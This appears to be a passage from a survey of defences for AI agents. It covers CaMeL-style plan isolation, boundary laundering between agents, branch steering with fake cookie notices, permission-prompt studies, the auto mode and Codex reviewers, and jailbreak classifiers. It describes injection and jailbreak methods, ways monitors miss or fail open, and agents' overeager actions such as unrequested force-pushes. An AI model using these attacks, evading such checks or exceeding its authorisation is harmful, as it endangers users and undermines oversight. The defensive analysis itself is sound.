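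The plan alone doesn't protect arguments here either. To fill in a recipient or an account number, the executing model reads the untrusted text, and a planted instruction may lead it to use the attacker's value. An and colleagues found it hard to make models ignore such instructions, so they let the model respond to them harmlessly. IPIGuard prompts the model to put any instruction it finds into a separate new call, doesn't run that call, and tells the model that the call succeeded. The model then returns to the user's task and fills in the real argument. With free reads allowed, this reduced the attack success rate from 4.8% to 0.6%. But it relies on the planted text looking like an extra instruction. The false contact address in the second attack is a wrong fact, not an instruction, so the model would probably copy it.

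### Planning one step at a time with FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the labels but doesn't require a complete plan at the start. The planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

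There are two main policies. A call with serious consequences may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context, meaning that it had read no untrusted text. Data may leave only if all the recipients are allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, requires only one of these conditions for tools that send data out. The assistant can therefore send a file to somebody new at the user's request, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

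Sometimes the planning model has to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted and the first policy blocks most further actions. The alternative is to ask a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put the meeting in the calendar:

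1. The assistant reads the emails into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and FIDES accepts only yes or no.
3. The planning model reads that answer. If it is yes, a second question extracts the date and participants into another variable.
4. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker who controls an email can change a yes-or-no answer about it from no to yes, but can't fit an instruction into a single bit. A policy may therefore treat the answer as safe enough to act on. The attacker could still get a fake meeting into the calendar, which is tolerable, but the same risk would be much less tolerable if the action were a payment.

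### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to all these designs is that a plan made blind fails when the right action depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues make this precise. For each possible state d of the user's data, let S(d) be the set of call sequences, including the final answer, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

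where the intersection runs over all possible states, so that a single sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent because the agent can pass them along unread. Completing the tasks on a to-do list isn't.

They classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks, many of which tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 59.0% of the office tasks and 52.5% of the banking tasks, while an undefended agent completed 75.0% and 98.8%. FIDES still did better than an ordinary agent under the same policies, which completed about 37% of each. Hiding text can also lead to decisions based on poor evidence. In one task, the user wanted a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the payment descriptions,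 so the model decided from the amounts that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy because the model had read nothing untrusted.

One reply is to write conditional plans. A CaMeL program can, for example, create an event if the quarantined model finds a meeting request and stop otherwise. This works when the planning model can foresee the cases, but the model can't foresee everything that might be on a to-do list. An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't ask agents to carry out such lists at all, because a planted task looks just like a real one. They are right about the danger, but people will still want an agent that can pay the bills on a list.

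Kolluri and colleagues instead let the agent plan again as it learns more. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES. It has access to the labels and policies, and must explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. It can then open the variable and accept an untrusted context, or ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them trusted. For an email with ten tasks that each require approval, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses an email that also contains a planted eleventh task, the agent can carry out that task without asking again.

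On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without needing any human decision, and FIDES completed 50.1%. An agent that had to ask before every consequential call completed 24.3%. No people took part in these tests. Instead, Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed a policy check and assumed that the user would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks.

CaMeLoT, the system of Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and possible steps between them, then uses a model checker, a program that searches every path for a violation. The rules are in temporal logic, which can express order and eventual outcomes. The rule that a security agent must resolve or escalate its tickets becomes

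AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)).

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path." A checker with the complete plan can examine later steps, unlike a monitor that only watches a run, but it can't ensure that the tools will work. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. Most of the rest depend on facts available only while the plan runs, such as who can read a file. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested seven deliberately unsafe plans. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. Checking a plan before it runs avoids wasted work, but it doesn't give the planning model the information it lacks. In a test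 on 97 ordinary tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, both systems blocked the plan in 17 cases. In another 22, the plan passed both checks but didn't do what the user wanted.

### Several agents that hand work to each other

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to also send the data to an outside email address.

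The first two agents handled the text correctly, as the contents of a variable. The coordinating agent's program then sent the notification agent a request consisting of "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and the text of the summary. The notification agent treats requests from the coordinator as trusted user requests, so its planning model read the planted instruction as part of the task and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source can fail this way if agents can use one tool's result in their next request.

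Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The first is a message containing only trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The second is any tool output, which travels separately as a variable with its labels attached. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the separation relies on the interpreter's tracking rather than on the planning model. That tracking has the gap that Garby and others found.

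Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents. They used no policies on arguments, so the tests cover only attacks on the choice of action. Average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell too:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
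|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks because it refused the other 52, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest, which fits Fable 5 better than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models seem to plan better without seeing the data. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, so CaMeL lowered its performance by about 21 percentage points without adding protection against these attacks. Protection against stronger attacks might have justified that loss.

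Most of the lost tasks failed because the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a screen clicks at coordinates instead of calling a mail or calendar tool. The same click could close a window or confirm a purchase, depending on what is at those coordinates, so a policy that only allows or blocks clicks gives little control over what the agent does. The agent also normally looks at the screen before every step, which seems to rule out planning in advance.

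The structure of some web pages helps separate untrusted content from the rest. Kolluri and colleagues ran Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where it received each page as structured text. They labeled all user-written content as untrusted and hid it in variables, but left the site's own buttons and fields visible. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no human approval. It completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent, which was often distracted by the planted instructions. However, the tasks were easy for this design because the agent only had to upvote a post or leave a comment, which it could do without reading the post.

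*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planning model never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches for what the screen might show. At each branch point, a quarantined model describes the screen, and the program checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible" and follows one of the branches written in advance. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

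They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Of 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the isolated agent completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The paper's headline claim that the design keeps up to 57% of performance uses the five-attempt figure, which assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. A user who gives the agent a task once should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

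An attacker still can't add an action to the plan but can influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to find the cookie notice and click it away. The quarantined model returned the position of the fake one, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped this for simple banner ads, but not for more elaborate ads that could also disguise their code. A second model that reviewed each click couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate clicks, and small changes to an ad's pixels got past it even at its strictest setting. Cookie notices are an easy target because nearly every web plan handles them the same way and the attacker only has to deceive the quarantined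 model once. To misdirect a bank transfer, an attacker would have to predict a much more specific plan and deceive the model several times in a row.

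## Asking a person or a second model to approve

Fixed rules and fixed plans work poorly when a request leaves something open. A rule can compare a recipient with an address in the user's request, but it can't determine whether "sort out Thursday's event" covers paying the registration fee. Coding agents run into such questions constantly, and the major products pass them to the user or a second model for judgment. Either can serve as a release component, but the protection then depends on the quality of the answers.

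### How people answer permission prompts

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's figures from March 2026, and 97% in its August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When Claude presents a plan for a task, users reject 39% of the plans, which shows that they are willing to say no. They may find more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure inattention.

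Users also approve actions in advance by creating standing permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly everything a shell can. (It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts.

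*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent without restrictions. Permissions like these make a default-deny gate nearly default-allow, without anyone changing the program.

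*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

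Reviewing an agent's code carefully did not clearly go with reviewing its actions carefully. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to files, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review.

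These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and automated ones, so the exact percentages don't carry over to developers in general. Another survey had similar results, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

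### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Surveys can't show how many dangerous commands people approve in practice, so Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

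The testers caught the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, its automatic alternative to manual approval, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

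The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Adding a reviewer of this kind behind the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the testers' own reports that they grew more careless, but some of the decline could be because people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

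The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no code of their own to lose, were presumably eager to finish, and could reasonably assume they couldn't destroy anything in a paid study. A developer with access to a live customer database has more reason to read the prompt. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which favors a classifier built to recognize danger. And it didn't measure wrong refusals, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is still strong evidence that showing someone a prompt doesn't guarantee they have considered the command.

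People do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

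In a second group, a model screened the actions and referred only the doubtful ones to the participants. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved 46% of them. Participants in a third group wrote standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

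Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were oversteps. A developer may see hundreds of shell commands, almost none of them bad. The oversteps were also mild enough that some approvals were probably sincere. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The 13.6% result therefore applies to one kind of prompt in one setting, and clearer prompts could well improve on it.

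### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a second model. Anthropic made it the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, gives the order in which the program decides:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule stops the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt and a narrow "allow" rule releases the action. Auto mode ignores broad rules such as "allow any Python command", because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
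2. It releases actions on a list of safe tools that only read, such as opening a file or searching for text.
3. It releases edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version control. Some protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration, don't qualify.
4. It sends everything else to the classifier. In a first stage, the model outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't block, the action runs.
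5. If the first stage blocks the action, the same model considers it again in a second stage, this time reasoning before it answers. If it now finds the action acceptable, the action runs.
6. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way.

The second stage is meant to reduce cost and false alarms. It can only release actions that the first stage stopped, so it can't stop anything the first stage released.

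The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own messages, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It doesn't receive tool results either, because attackers plant their instructions there. If a check like this guarded the office assistant, the classifier would receive the user's request for a summary of Thursday's event, followed by a call that emails the bank's message to an outside address. The planted instructions couldn't influence the classifier because it wouldn't receive them, and it could still detect that the email has nothing to do with the request.

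In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer text gave the agent's framing more influence. A classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it did not receive their messages.

Hiding tool results from the classifier makes wrong actions harder to catch when the target of an action appears only in an earlier result. If the user asks the agent to cancel a job and it cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a checking procedure based on the open-source agent Qwen Code, which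 also hides tool results. Even when the user's request specified exactly which jobs the agent could cancel, nine models missed an average of 60% of the wrong cancellations. With the tool results added, they missed 4%. The tests included no planted instructions, so they measured the benefit of showing tool results but not the risk.

Anthropic has since made Claude Code look up selected facts itself in some cases and pass them to the classifier. For example, it checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it. In other cases, the classifier blocks the command. If a command deletes everything in a folder whose name comes only from an earlier result, for instance, the classifier blocks it until someone puts the actual name in the command or in a message.

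After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual prompts. In March 2026, a run without a user to ask ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working and can keep trying. This weakens the limit in runs that nobody is watching. The refusal does reveal less than before, because in most sessions it is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of an explanation.

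### What the classifier misses and why

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data out.

| | False blocks in real tool calls | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
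|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks, but it also released some harmful actions that the first stage had stopped. More than half of the overeager actions that got through were ones the first stage had stopped. A company that cares more about missed harm than about interruptions might reasonably prefer the first stage alone.

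The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52, which is a small sample. To find the range of true miss rates p that are compatible with it, let X be the number of misses in 52 independent cases and solve

P(X ≥ 9) = 0.025 for the lower limit and P(X ≤ 9) = 0.025 for the upper limit.

This gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 30% for the share of overeager actions the classifier misses. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The way Anthropic collected the cases adds more uncertainty, because the set includes only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

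In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treats the cleanup request as permission for the force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

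Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that users often don't say what they are permitting. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. They also blocked harmless actions at about the same rate as harmful ones, so the study found no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

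For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule they broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Missed, vague request | Missed, limits stated | False blocks, vague request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
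| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, and only 24 of Claude Code's went too far, so the table isn't a ranking of the products. But both kinds of error fell for all three, and just making the checkers stricter or more lenient couldn't have done that. When the agents received the clearer requests and started over, none proposed an action that went too far in 384 runs.

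The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users would have to know the limits and remember to state them. Anthropic's explanation still holds for the cases it examined, because the classifier can misread "clean up the PR" even if the user never thought about force-pushing. A checker that really treated every unmentioned action as forbidden would prevent both kinds of miss, but it would also block much legitimate work, because users don't mention most of what they want.

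### Real sessions and outside attackers

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severity 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

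This comparison involves real work, unlike the tester experiment, but users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each call by hand. Anthropic also recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious damage. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so this difference in work is less likely to explain all of it. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in general.

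Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, to test the classifier on artificial attacks that Apollo inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got through, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

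That 7% includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. On the unseen ones, the classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had started at the same 12% there, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and the miss rate in ordinary traffic may be quite different. (A separate test by the company Trajectory Labs covered planted instructions only.)

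### Approval in Codex and GitLab

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user for approval when it needs to do something outside it, such as reach a website. Users who tire of these requests can switch to Full Access, which removes the limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a third option, in which a second Codex agent answers the requests instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same, and the reviewer never examines what happens inside it.

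Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups. This access helps it identify the target of an action but also exposes it to planted text. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead it into approving commands. It caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, which isn't comparable to Anthropic's 83% because the test cases differ.

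OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved about 99% of real requests that users had approved. This makes the reviewer convenient, but the figure is weak evidence of good judgment if those users were approving requests without checking them.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

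GitLab, a software development platform, relies on people and fixed settings. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three modes an administrator can choose for each tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" shows the user a card with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. By default, read-only tools run without approval, while tools that write or delete need it. A project can tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them.

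If GitLab's service for looking up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. But according to GitLab's documentation, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". The system therefore fails open when an administrator forgets to set a rule, which is probably more common than the lookup service failing.

### Is auto mode a gate or a filter?

Auto mode is a gate by the first of the two questions, since a missing verdict means denial. Yang and colleagues accidentally showed how much this matters when they replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code had treated every refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. A gate that fails closed can therefore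 do well on a test of missed harm even when its checker isn't working.

Anthropic's auto mode is mostly a filter, because permission matters mainly as a way to lift a block. According to *Configure auto mode*, some actions, such as sending private data outside, stay blocked whatever the user says. A listed exception or a specific request from the user can lift other blocks. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't.

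The list of blocked actions has grown with successive releases. For example, later versions also block deleting files from shared temporary folders by pattern and posting a link that contains the private data in its URL. Earlier versions had left each added action unblocked, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder identified in lists of prohibitions.

Auto mode works more like a permission check when data leaves the computer. Its classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories connected to it at the start of the session, and treats every other destination as external until the user lists it. The Codex reviewer's decisions depend more on potential harm. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits of each request, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

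A user can give the classifier further limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier will apply them, but Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may remove the message that set the limit. A "deny" rule in the settings isn't lost this way. It takes effect before the classifier, and no request or exception can override it.

An "ask" rule likewise prompts the user regardless of what the classifier would have decided. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The same rule would suit the office assistant, which sends few enough emails that its user could read each one first. But people may not read the prompts even when there are fewer of them. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

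## Filtering what the agent produces

An output filter blocks what it detects as harmful and lets everything else through, so nobody has to list the permitted actions in advance. A developer can place one on the text the model writes, the tool results it reads, the tool calls it proposes, or the effects of those calls. The filter has different evidence available at each point.

### Classifiers that read text

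Many of today's filters began as safeguards for chatbots. One of the best known is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify other models' conversations. Its input is a user's prompt, with or without the assistant's reply, inside a template that lists 14 hazard categories. According to the documentation page *Llama Guard*, it outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the latest version, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and also classifies images.

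Anthropic's constitutional classifiers cover a narrower range of topics, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from these rules. The first generation had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

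Classifiers that judged the reply without the prompt missed some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless. Others scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a codebase and had the model reassemble it. The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is less than half the old one, though two is a small number to base a comparison on.

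The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. This check is a linear probe, which computes a score from the guarded model's own internal activations:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the raw scores over several neighboring tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole reply to be flagged.

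Exchanges that the probe flags go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a summary by United Nations University. The complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation, and added about 1% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic's current Fable models (5, 5.1 and 5.2) run classifiers on every user request. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead, according to Anthropic. A false alarm then lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't block it.

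Users may not notice when a filter isn't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. A broken default-deny check would have stopped the replies, and somebody would have complained on the first day.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the filter raises an alarm. Two rates describe the result:

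true positive rate (TPR) = harmful cases flagged / all harmful cases

false positive rate (FPR) = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless cases, so the detection rate and false-positive rate mean little separately. To compare designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot sessions.

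Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and says a cybersecurity request now has to "look very clearly safe" to get through. At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. A filter with such a low threshold for blocking works much like a default-deny gate, because it blocks whatever it doesn't classify as safe.

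Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained it. The number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so it's unclear how much the change weakened protection, if at all.

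The right threshold also depends on whether attackers can observe the filter. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards against using it to develop frontier language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and called hiding them the wrong tradeoff. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

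### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's tool calls is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million calls include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 90. They also include 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. That makes 10,089 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them is real. If π is the share of calls that are harmful, then

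share of alarms that are real = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The next table keeps the 90% detection rate and changes only the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Harmful calls caught | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The 0.4% is the false block rate of Claude Code's auto mode on Anthropic's own traffic, and the 0.05% comes from the constitutional classifiers, which judge conversations rather than tool calls. Even at 0.05%, about five out of six alarms are false. If the filter in the 0.05% row caught all 100 harmful calls, the share of real alarms would rise only from 15% to 17%.

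Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. If half the calls in a test are harmful, 99% of the alarms from the filter with the 1% false positive rate will be correct.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. If the agent looks for another way to do the task, 10,000 false alarms in a million calls may be tolerable. If every alarm goes to a person, that person has to examine about 111 false alarms for every real one. They would probably miss some real ones, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw among harmless ones.

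A two-stage filter helps because the first stage raises the proportion of harmful calls among those the second stage checks. If 1 in 10,000 calls is harmful and the first stage forwards a tenth of all calls, including nearly all the harmful ones, about 1 in 1,000 of the forwarded calls is harmful.

### Detectors on tool results

An injection detector scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent's model reads them. These detectors are often small. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and the smaller one is light enough to screen every request, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Prompt Guard 2 can also protect Llama Guard, which is itself a language model and therefore open to prompt injection.

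Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the company ProtectAI on 284 attack texts and 177 harmless ones in three languages:

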